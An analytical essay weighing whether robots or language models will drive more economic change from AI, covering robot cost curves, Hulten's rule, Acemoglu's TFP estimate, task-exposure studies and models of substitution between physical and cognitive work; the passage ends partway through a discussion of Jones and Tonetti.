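# Whether robots or language models drive economic change from AI, and how robot costs scale

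## The claim that robots matter more than language models

Physical automation is the use of machines to move or change material things, from welding arms in car plants to driverless taxis. Software AI produces information, such as text, computer code or decisions, and its main form is the language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Software AI has had most of the attention and money since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But some economists, engineers and investors expect robots to have the larger economic effect, because people spend so much of their working time making, moving, cleaning and repairing things. Others think robots will stay expensive and limited to narrow tasks for a long time while software spreads. The two sides often mean different things by "robot" and "economic effect".

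### The machines and the models

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, or a similar machine, that works in production and usually stays at one station. It runs on mains power and repeats a motion, such as a weld, and engineers lay out the line so that the next part arrives in the right place. A mobile warehouse robot travels over floors that its owner controls. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) put Amazon's fleet at more than 750,000 robots, ranging from flat, wheeled machines that lift and carry whole shelves to arms that sort products.

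A humanoid has a roughly human body, and its makers intend it to work in places built for people, such as kitchens, so that nobody has to rebuild them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagined a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry food to the residents, restock cupboards, collect laundry and bring water for residents' pills.

A language model is software that developers train on huge quantities of text. It produces text, such as answers, reports, program code, and commands that operate other software. It has no body, and a firm can use it with computers and an internet connection, which most offices already have.

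That list leaves out the self-driving car. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes self-driving cars. (Anthropic makes the language model Claude, so it has a stake in the comparison.) Whether cars count matters because some of the best arguments against robots are specifically about humanoids.

The two technologies also overlap. Newer robots often carry a vision-language model, which is a language model joined to a component that processes images. Language models can also write a robot's software. In a November 2025 experiment, Anthropic had teams of its employees program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and randomly chose which teams could use Claude. The teams with Claude took about half as long. In 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise without the human teams, and Claude wrote the control programs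 itself. Fetching a beach ball is much simpler than warehouse work, but if a language model one day programs warehouse robots too, it is not obvious which technology should get the credit for the extra parcels they handle. Anyone who ranks the two has to choose a rule for assigning that credit.

### Three premises

The claim that robots matter more than language models depends on three premises. The first is that much of the economy is physical work. The second is that physical work limits what the rest of the economy can produce, so a shortage of physical labour would soon limit the gains from cheap cognitive work. The third is that robots are becoming cheap and capable enough to do the physical work. A person can accept one premise and doubt the others, and proponents of the claim emphasise different ones.

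Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI adoption, argues from history. In a post that Smith (2026) quoted in March in *Ethan Mollick*, he granted that white-collar work will change, and added that "the physical economy is where previous Industrial Revolutions have occurred". This is a modest form of the claim, since it doesn't depend on robots being cheap now. The history is a little more mixed, though. Steam moved workers into factories and electricity changed production lines, but the IMF (2025) noted that information technology reshaped firms' administrative functions.

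Parikh (2026) made a fuller economic case in *الروبوتات وليست الدردشة الآلية يمكنها تحقيق مكاسب الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a newspaper column whose Arabic title means roughly that robots, not chatbots, can deliver the gains from AI. Parikh expects the larger gain in factories. He argued that manufacturers in rich countries complain that they cannot find workers, while graduates for office jobs are plentiful. He also quoted Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rus thinks language models may bring gains sooner, but that physical AI could in theory raise productivity more in the long run, because it addresses physical bottlenecks and most working hours are still spent on physical tasks.

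"Most" looks too strong, at least for the United States. Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the Anthropic study, put physical tasks at 46% of US working time. That share is large enough to support the premise about size, but it does not show that there is a bottleneck.

Whether physical work is a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another in production. If a building firm suddenly gets architects' drawings for free, it still needs bricklayers, so it builds hardly any more houses than before, and bricklayers account for a larger share of the cost of each house. Here the elasticity is below 1, and the scarcer input limits output. If the free drawings let the firm switch to designs that need very few bricks, the elasticity is higher, and above 1 the shortage of bricklayers limits the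 firm much less. Rus and Parikh's claim depends on the elasticity between thinking and physical work being below 1 across the whole economy.

The boldest versions of the claim are about cost. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, says robots are already approaching cost parity with human labour across much of the global economy. The commentator Sammartino, in *ChatGPT won't take your job, the robots will*, expects the shock to manual jobs within this decade. He says entry-level humanoids cost about $16,000 and that the cost of building one fell by around 40% in a single year. Anthropic, by contrast, estimates that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of US job tasks.

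Part of the gap comes from comparing a robot's purchase price with the cost of the work it does. A $16,000 robot is not cheap labour if it needs a person standing next to it. But estimates of the hourly cost also differ, and the two figures in the title of Minevich (2026), *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, are about seventeenfold apart.

The rest of the gap is about the future and depends on what one thinks makes costs fall. Anthropic calculated that if robot prices keep to their past trend, robots will take 40 years to become the cheaper option for 10% of US work. In *Physical AI*, the investor Palihapitiya (2026) put the necessary fall in cost at about 70%. These figures are consistent, since Choi put the past trend at about 3% a year, which compounds to a fall of about 70% over 40 years.

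An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, relates the fall in cost to cumulative production rather than time. Unit cost drops by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a robot that costs $100,000 when its maker has built 1,000 of them costs $80,000 at 2,000 and $64,000 at 4,000. On this illustrative curve, a 70% fall takes between five and six doublings, so cumulative production must reach about 42 times its starting level. Five doublings can take only a few years for a product that few have made yet, but may take decades for a mature one.

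A forecaster who treats humanoids as a new product will expect a much steeper fall in cost than one who extends the cost record of factory arms. This difference also explains the interest in Tesla's announcement about humanoid production. Palihapitiya reports that Tesla says it has begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year, though that figure is the line's capacity and not its actual output.

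People who expect robots to matter most disagree about which kind. Elon Musk at Tesla is betting on humanoids, and so is Sammartino. Travis Kalanick, whose industrial AI company Atoms received a $1.7 billion investment in 2026, thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in human surroundings and that industry needs machines built for one job. Parikh's view is closer to Kalanick's, arguing that a factory is a closed space that its owners can design around the machine.

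### The case for software, and the case against robots

These are separate cases, and a good argument for one can be useless for the other.

The first argument for language models is that they spread quickly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and attributed this partly to language models running on digital infrastructure that firms already have. Robots lack this advantage, but use is a weak measure of economic effect, since an employee who edits one email a week with AI counts as a user.

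Sequoia's *The Cognitive Revolution* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history as Mollick. The venture-capital firm divides a world economy of about $120 trillion roughly equally between cognitive and physical work. It argues that machines have been taking over physical work for 200 years but have barely started on cognitive work, so the coming change will be bigger and faster than the Industrial Revolution. But mechanisation took over the physical work that machines could do without seeing or adapting. People still do a lot of work by hand, most of which those machines could not do.

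Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, described past forecasts about automation that failed in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (2026). Exhibitors at the 1964 World's Fair in New York showed robots that were supposed to take over the housework soon, and later forecasters expected truck drivers to be obsolete as soon as 2019. Cappelli also doubted the case for software. He called language models expensive to introduce, with most of the cost at the start, and found few cases in which they had taken over many jobs. His argument lowers expectations for both technologies but does not rank them. Past failures are also only a reason to be suspicious of new forecasts, and they do not show what is wrong with a particular machine.

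In the Financial Times column *AI does not mean the robots are coming*, Harding argues that better AI does not solve the hardware problems of robots, such as motors, touch and batteries. Harding therefore expects today's investors to end up as disappointed as those behind Pepper, a humanoid that the Japanese investor SoftBank backed in 2014. Pepper's makers built 27,000 and stopped in 2021. The column ends with a joke that it is far easier to make a robot that writes bad poetry. The joke no longer describes language models well, but the argument about hardware does not depend on it.

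In his Financial Times column, Harding was sceptical about androids but fairly close to believing in other kinds of physical automation. He called self-driving a vast market and the real-world problem that AI can most easily tackle, because the car's body and power source already work. He also expected machine vision to widen what factory arms can do.

Sexton thinks cars are harder than humanoids in at least one respect. Both will encounter rare situations that their training did not cover, but a humanoid is light and slow, so its mistakes should usually do less damage than a car's.

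A few writers hold intermediate views. Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect physical AI to spread task by task, which would make a single verdict on "robots" rather uninformative. In *Smarter Robots, Better People* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, the writer gives up an earlier hope that generative AI would leave manufacturing alone, but does not claim that physical jobs will change more than office ones.

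### What "main driver" can mean

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because "the main driver of economic change" can refer to productivity, jobs and wages, investment or long-run growth.

Economists who care about productivity usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that bakes a tenth more bread with the same bakers and ovens raises its TFP by a tenth, but one that needs a tenth more of both to do so leaves its TFP unchanged. A robot that costs as much as the worker it replaces raises output per worker but leaves TFP about the same, because it replaces labour with capital. Cheap software could raise TFP more, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*, reported in July that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm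 Apollo, thought the gains were taking longer than expected.

The answer can be different for jobs and wages, because a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still replaces the worker. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots. The record for language models is much shorter. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses data on how people use AI to study wages and employment in 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, but ChatGPT existed for only the last few of those years. Comparing such different periods is little help in predicting which technology will displace more people from now on.

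Software AI attracts far more investment than robotics. Hamel (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, put spending on AI infrastructure at more than $1 trillion by the end of 2026. Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of the year, according to figures cited by Palihapitiya. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because start-up funding leaves out what Tesla and Amazon spend on their own robots, and data centres train robot models as well as chatbots. The chipmaker Nvidia sells to both sides, so its revenue allows a cleaner comparison. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls physical AI the next wave, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the company's revenue from robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion a year out of roughly $303 billion, or 3%.

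The robots-first claim looks most plausible for long-run growth, where the evidence is also thinnest. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first rapidly improve AI, and that robots and factories will then rapidly build more robots and factories. Some kinds of technological progress might not speed up until the second period, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments. The new factories would in turn supply more energy and computing power for AI. If this is right, software AI would start the process and physical automation would determine much of how far it goes, so neither is clearly the main driver.

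The answer depends on the date as much as on the measure. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom the IMF cites, found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it were small at first and firms had to reorganise around it. The data available in 1820 would have supported an economist who dismissed steam. Robots would reach the 10% mark for US work in the 2060s if prices followed their past trend, but around 2040 in Anthropic's fastest scenario, which Palihapitiya describes as costs falling up to four times faster. People who think language models will matter more in 2030 may therefore have no disagreement with people who think robots will matter more in 2060. The dispute is about the decades between. On Anthropic's numbers, robots would reach the 10% mark about 25 years sooner if their costs fell by up to 12% a year instead of 3%.

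## How much work each kind of automation can reach

When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by approximately those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. This rule comes from Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. If parcel delivery makes up 2% of GDP and better vans make it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The same calculation applies whether the saving comes from a van, a robot or a route-planning program, so we can use it to compare robots with language models.

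### Small changes and large ones

The rule works for small changes because firms have usually adjusted their mix of inputs already. If a shop spends $2 of every $100 on delivery and delivery gets 10% cheaper, it saves 20 cents. The shop may also deliver more and keep fewer branches, but this adds almost nothing to the gain, because a shop that stood to gain much from the switch would have made it before delivery got cheaper. The rule also needs prices that roughly reflect costs and benefits, which research lacks because much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.

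The rule fails for large savings because they change the shares. *Consequences of automating remote work*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, gives two historical cases. Farming was most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but after mechanisation it is only 1–2% of US GDP, so cutting farming costs by another 10% would add at most 0.2% to GDP. In the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, cheaper spinning and weaving made textiles a bigger part of the British economy.

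The error can be large. Epoch AI estimates that people could do 34% of US job tasks remotely, with only a computer and an internet connection. If software did all of them at no cost, Hulten's rule would give a gain of 34%. Epoch AI instead used a production function, a formula that relates output to the amounts of remote and non-remote work, and increased the amount of remote work 100- to 1,000-fold. It assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to non-remote jobs.

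With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which Epoch AI considers pessimistic, GDP roughly doubles. A hand calculation gives a similar result. The workers who move raise non-remote labour from 66 units to 83, an increase of 26%. At this elasticity, once remote work is practically unlimited, output per unit of non-remote labour settles at 1/0.66 of its old level, or about 1.5 times. Multiplying the two gives about 1.9. Even this pessimistic case gives nearly three times the gain that the simple rule does. With an elasticity of 10, GDP grows more than tenfold. Which of the two cases is more realistic depends on how far scarce physical work limits what abundant remote work can add.

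### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The best-known application of the rule to AI comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that he first circulated in 2024, estimated what AI would add to US TFP over ten years. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) writes the formula as a product of four numbers:

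TFP gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × saving per task

Task scope is the share of wages paid for tasks AI could help with. Acemoglu put it at about 20%, based on a 2023 study that rated the tasks of US occupations. Feasibility is the share of that work where AI would pay for itself, which he put at 23%, based on a study of computer vision. For the saving on labour costs, he averaged the results of two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer support (14%), to get 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of the total cost of these tasks. Multiplying these gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.27 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

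This estimate reflects what AI could do in 2023, since the task ratings date from that year and both experiments used models from that year or earlier. The 23% also applies poorly to language models. A firm that wants a camera system to inspect its products has to pay someone to train the system on those products, which is only worthwhile above a certain scale, whereas it can rent a language model that already works.

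Newer ratings are considerably higher. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used three recent models to score all 19,281 tasks in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. At the study's fourth stage of AI capability, the average exposure score was between 33 and 47 out of 100, depending on the model and on whether it scored each task whole or piece by piece. Treating this as a task scope of 40% is a stretch, because it is a plain average over tasks and ignores pay, but it does show that estimates are rising.

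Acemoglu's estimate that AI saves 27% of the labour per task is also open to question. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task as directly exposed only if a 2026 chatbot cuts the time it takes by at least half at equal quality, the same threshold the 2023 ratings used. A task that meets this definition should therefore save at least 50% of the labour. But the ratings are guesses about what AI could save, while the 27% comes from experiments that measured what workers did save.

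The table changes his inputs one at a time and keeps the labour share at 0.535. Only the top row is Acemoglu's.

| Inputs | Task scope | Feasibility | Saving on labour | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Newer task ratings | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Tasks also take half the time | 40% | 23% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Half of the exposed work also pays | 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% |

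The bottom row is about eight times Acemoglu's figure. Roughly doubling each input is enough to reach it, without assuming a new growth regime. At that point, the saving is so large that the rule becomes unreliable.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reran Acemoglu's framework with a wider definition of exposure, counting a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It also spread the gains over time, based on how quickly firms adopted the commercial web and cloud computing.

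*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. This seems a fair criticism of scope, because his formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do and so excludes products that do not exist yet. The formula has the same gap when applied to robots, so the omission distorts a comparison between robots and language models less than it distorts a forecast for either.

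### How much work is physical

Ratings of exposure to software AI exclude most physical work by design. *Who Counts as Exposed?* instructs its rating model to mark a task as unexposed if more than half of it is physical or needs someone there in person. Comparing robots with software therefore requires counting the work these ratings exclude.

One approach is to ask which jobs people can do from home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of US workers and ruled out any occupation that met any of several conditions, such as working outdoors every day, walking most of the time, or handling objects as a very important part of the job. That left 37% of jobs, which account for 46% of wages. They call the 37% an upper bound. It includes 98% of teachers and would be about six percentage points lower without them.

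Epoch AI's similar figure of 34% is a share of tasks, not jobs. Few jobs consist only of remote tasks. Epoch AI found that an occupation's five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. People working from home during the pandemic could do a few tasks badly or put them off, but software that takes over a job has to handle all of the job's tasks.

Not all of the remaining work is work for robots. Occupations that fail Dingel and Neiman's test on a single condition account for 14% of employment, and the most common such condition is working directly with the public. A receptionist, for example, has to be in the building but lifts very little, so a screen might replace more of the job than a mechanical arm would.

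*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from the McKinsey Global Institute, separates physical from non-physical work more directly. It splits about 800 US occupations into some 2,000 activities and identifies the abilities each activity requires. It finds that 35% of work hours need physical abilities such as strength, dexterity or moving around. This is well below the 46% of working time that Choi reported from Anthropic's study, so the estimated share of physical work depends a lot on how each study defines it.

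They then compared each activity with existing machines, including ones that researchers have shown only in a laboratory. Machines could in theory do 57% of US work hours. "Agents", their term for any machine that does non-physical work, could do 44% of all hours, and robots could do 13%. Agents could do about two thirds of the non-physical hours, but robots could do only a little over a third of the physical ones. The 57% comes from the later of two expert scenarios, and the earlier one gives 65%.

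### The same calculation for robots

Measured in hours, software can reach 3.4 times as much US work as robots can. But Hulten's rule weights tasks by their cost, and the physical jobs that robots could mostly do pay less. Yee and colleagues put average pay at $42,000 in "robot-centric" occupations, such as stockers, welders and cooks, and at $70,000 in "agent-centric" ones, such as accountants, lawyers and software developers.

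Average pay across all of Yee and colleagues' groups works out at about $68,000. If the 13% of hours that robots could do are paid at $42,000, they make up about 8% of US wages. Yee and colleagues put the more automatable non-physical work at about 40% of wages, five times the robot share. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, software would add about 1.3% to TFP over ten years and robots about 0.3%.

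The 8% is rough, because robots would also take over some hours in better-paid jobs. The link between robots and lower-paid work is better supported, because an index built in a completely different way also shows it. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground. They had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, and combined the ratings with data on how much each of 774 occupations relies on those abilities. Exposure to robots was higher in occupations with lower wages and educational requirements, the opposite of the pattern for generative AI.

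Their index ranks occupations but doesn't give a share of hours, so it can't be used in the formula. Some of the ranks also need careful interpretation. Airline pilots are in the top twenty, which shows that not all work with machines is badly paid. Door-to-door sellers rank near the bottom even though they walk all day, presumably because the job is mostly talking.

### Other countries

The split between software and robots is much the same in Germany, even though it is an industrial economy. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) applied the McKinsey method to ten European countries and found that machines could do 58% of work hours, 44 points through software and 14 through robots. For Germany, they estimated that physical work makes up 36% of hours, and that software could do 45% of all hours and robots 14%. The pay gap between robot-centric jobs ($38,000)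 and agent-centric jobs ($57,000) is narrower in Germany, which slightly favors robots. Johansson and colleagues expect manufacturing to account for about a quarter of the value from automation in Germany by 2030, but some of that value would come from software, because manufacturers also employ buyers, planners and accountants.

A smaller share of jobs can be done from home in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that the share was below 25% in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Countries with less than a third of US income per person may have only half the US share. Even these estimates may be too high for poorer countries, because the classification assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere.

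If the US split were reversed, so that physical work took up 65% of hours instead of 35%, and machines could still do the same fraction of each kind of work, software and robots would each reach about 24% of hours. Robots would then tie with software by this measure rather than come first.

Even if robots and language models could do the same amount of work, prices would probably favor language models. A robot costs about as much in a poor country as in a rich one, while the worker it would replace costs far less. Robots therefore save the least money in poor countries, which have the most physical work for them to do. Office wages are lower there too, but a language model needs no shipping or spare parts, and a firm can pay for it by the hour.

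### What is worth automating at today's prices

All of these shares describe what machines could do in principle. Yee and colleagues stress that their estimate is not a forecast and that adoption may take decades. Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because it ignores cost, safety rules and what current robots can do.

Choi reported from the Anthropic study that robots can do 74% of physical tasks, or about a third of all work, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3%. McKinsey's estimate of the share of work robots can do is much lower, at 13%. Part of the difference may come from how well a robot has to do a task before it counts. The difference hardly matters for the economy today, because under either estimate robots are cheaper than people for almost none of the work. Even if robots saved as much on that 0.3% as AI does in Acemoglu's estimate, about 14% of total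 cost, the TFP gain would be 0.04%.

Where a robot only just beats a person on cost, the gain is smaller still, because under Hulten's rule it is proportional to the cost saving. This is why the purchase price of a humanoid gets so much attention. Yee and colleagues think the price of advanced, safe humanoids, now $150,000 to $500,000 each in the United States, would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before firms used them on a large scale. These prices don't include running costs.

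Software also has a gap between what it can do and how much firms use it. Sartor and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, one finding that models could complete about half of the tasks open to language models at least as well as an average worker, and the other that only 11% of large US companies in the S&P 500 had integrated AI deeply. The price of the software probably explains little of this gap. Firms also have to reorganise, which they tend to do slowly. Yee and colleagues note that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, although the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. Firms would have to reorganise in the same way to use robots, and robots would also have to become much cheaper.

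### Broad automation, and how much of it needs machines

The calculation so far covers ordinary work, but several heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expect AI to do most of its good through research. If they are right, shares of hours and wages understate the importance of automating research, because researchers are a small part of the workforce.

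Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes this with growth accounting. US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker, and about 0.8 points came from TFP growth. Acemoglu's figure of 0.66% for a decade of AI is less than one year of TFP growth at that rate. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for 0.2 points of the 1.9. Epoch AI adds another 0.2 for public research, which brings research's share of productivity growth to about 20%.

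Epoch AI then compares the effects of extra labour and extra research on output. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour produces about 6% more output. The effect of research is about a fifth as large, so 10% more research produces about 1.2% more output. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating labour broadly would therefore add much more output than automating research.

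But the same numbers also give a reason to invest in research. If labour in general has five times the effect of research labour and costs 20 times as much, then an extra dollar of research labour adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of labour in general. The advantage is somewhat smaller in practice because researchers also need equipment. Epoch AI replies that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so companies will use their AI systems elsewhere. This makes Epoch AI's argument a good one about where AI will earn its money and where the total gain will be, but it doesn't show that research is a poor use of any particular AI system.

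Epoch AI also expects AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers, because research is less purely mental than it looks. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, it judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important does. The others include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and operating electron microscopes. This argument is persuasive for laboratory science but much less so for mathematics or software, where the work isn't physical.

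Epoch AI's definition of broad automation includes physical work, but Epoch AI does not say how much of the value depends on that work. McKinsey's figures allow a rough estimate for the United States. Today's machines can automate work that earns 48% of wages there, and robots account for about 8 of those 48 percentage points, or a sixth.

As robots improve, the share of wages they can reach grows by more than the share of hours. About a third of US workers are in jobs that McKinsey expects to remain mostly human, such as nursing and firefighting. Physical activity that no current machine can do takes up about half of the hours in these jobs, and their average pay is $71,000. So the physical work that robots cannot do yet seems to be much better paid than the stocking and packing that they can. If the work they cannot do yet is valued at the average pay for these jobs, all physical work comes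 to about 30% of US wages. Adding every job that requires someone to be present, as Dingel and Neiman's method does, raises the figure to 54%.

By these estimates, software alone could deliver between 50% and 70% of the value of automating all work, as long as an hour of each kind of work stays worth what employers pay for it today. Those hourly values would change if software made mental work very cheap while physical work stayed scarce.

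## Whether scarce physical work limits what cheap thinking can add

The best theoretical argument for robots assumes that computers can already think at almost no cost. More thinking would then add little, and output would depend on how much physical work people and machines can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) suggests that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper builds on William Baumol's "cost disease". For example, a haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, so haircuts take up a larger share of spending as other things get cheaper.

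### A formula with two inputs

Economists often write this argument as a production function:

Y = (a·I^r + (1−a)·P^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, I is thinking (by people or software) and P is physical work (by people or machines). The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much thinking matters, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r), so it is 0.5 when r = −1 and 2 when r = 0.5.

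If r = −1, a = 0.5 and P = 1, one unit of thinking gives an output of 1. Ten units give 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, and 100 units give only 1.98. With unlimited thinking, the term containing I vanishes and output is 1/0.5, or 2, so output can at most double.

In a competitive market, an input earns what one more unit of it adds to output, so a tenfold increase in thinking also changes pay. Each unit of physical work earns 3.3 times what it did before, and physical work's share of income rises from 50% to 91%. A further 10% increase in thinking then raises output by less than 1%, compared with 9% for the same increase in physical work. A robot that is too expensive to replace a labourer at today's wages might easily pay for itself if those wages tripled.

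With an elasticity above 1, output has no ceiling. If r = 0.5, ten units of thinking give an output of 4.3, and a hundred give 30. Physical work also stops being essential, because with P = 0 output is still a quarter of I. This seems less absurd for the economy as a whole than for houses or food, since people can spend less on travel and more on things that exist only on a screen.

The table shows how much depends on the elasticity, with a = 0.5 and P = 1 throughout.

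| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | No limit |

How far the elasticity is below 1 matters, though people who debate this tend to ask only whether it is above or below 1. With an elasticity of 0.9, an economy's output has a ceiling at 512 times its current level, which would not be a concern for a long time.

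### Kording and Marinescu on intelligence saturation

Konrad Kording, who works on AI, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, built a model of the whole economy around this formula in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording says they spent about a year working out why their two fields expect such different things from AI.

They argue that the gains from intelligence saturate. They call anything that acts on the physical world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, an "effector". More intelligence makes an effector less wasteful, but adds nothing once the effector is working at its physical limits. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* makes the same point with a ball game, in which a smarter player hits more balls but cannot reach some of them, however clever the player is.

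The model divides work into an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that requires physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Workers move between the sectors until pay is equal. AI gradually takes over tasks in the intelligence sector, where it replaces people easily. The physical sector has its own machines, and their number stays fixed in the main simulations. Kording and Marinescu justify this by estimating that the price of AI halves about every six months, while the US capital stock grows by around 3% a year.

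Output rises throughout as AI takes over more tasks, but in the baseline simulation wages rise and then fall. Abundant intelligence raises wages by making each physical worker more productive. But workers displaced from the intelligence sector move into physical work and have to share the same machines, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later. Doubling the number of physical machines makes wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak.

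Once AI does all the intelligence tasks, everyone works in the physical sector, and more AI can only help them, though by less and less. Kording and Marinescu simulated a case in which full automation takes five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages climb quickly and then level off. If the stock doubles every two years, wages climb more slowly but still don't fall. At that slower pace, but with an elasticity of substitution of 1.33 between the sectors, wages fall before full automation and then grow without limit. Easy substitution raises output but hurts workers during the transition, because customers can replace what physical workers make with something virtual.

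In the model, wages can rise and then fall, but this isn't a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights, including the 0.2 on physical work, to illustrate this pattern. If that weight is 0.35 instead, wages keep rising. They say there is "no direct measurement" of the elasticity between the sectors, so they borrowed a figure of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in US manufacturing.

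The ceiling on output is more robust, since any elasticity below 1 produces one, but its height depends on the physical weight. A hand calculation using Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers shows unlimited AI raising output about 18-fold, or about eightfold with a physical weight of 0.35. They conclude that rapid progress in AI does not fundamentally change how the economy grows. That may be right for the very long run, after the gains have run out, but an 18-fold rise in output would be a much bigger change than the first century of the Industrial Revolution.

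They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners, for example, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. This is weak evidence about AI, because the differences between clever people are tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in thinking. Information technology is a better precedent. It added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power grew exponentially for decades.

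### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same logic to a long list of tasks instead of two inputs. Charles Jones also co-wrote the 2017 paper on what is essential and hard to improve. In their model, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest one. For example, a car plant with unlimited engines but only 100 gearboxes a day can build only 100 cars a day, so gearboxes are its weak link. Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work.

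One of their results looks odd at first. The moment at which a firm switches a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity, because the firm switches just when the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth like this:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

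Baseline growth comes from people getting better at given tasks and from gains unrelated to automation. In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Capital's share of income averaged 35%, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying capital's share by that 3.6-point gap gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than all of TFP growth, which leaves a baseline of roughly −0.1. Machines also improved at least 3 points a year faster than people in each of the five industries studied, which range from farming to software.

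They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks. In this scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to about zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvement then hardly affects total output. At least 87% of the TFP growth since 1950 disappears.

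That figure has changed a lot. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen, and the gap between machines and people at 5 points or more. The main change since then came in March, when they lowered the elasticity between tasks from 0.5 to 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

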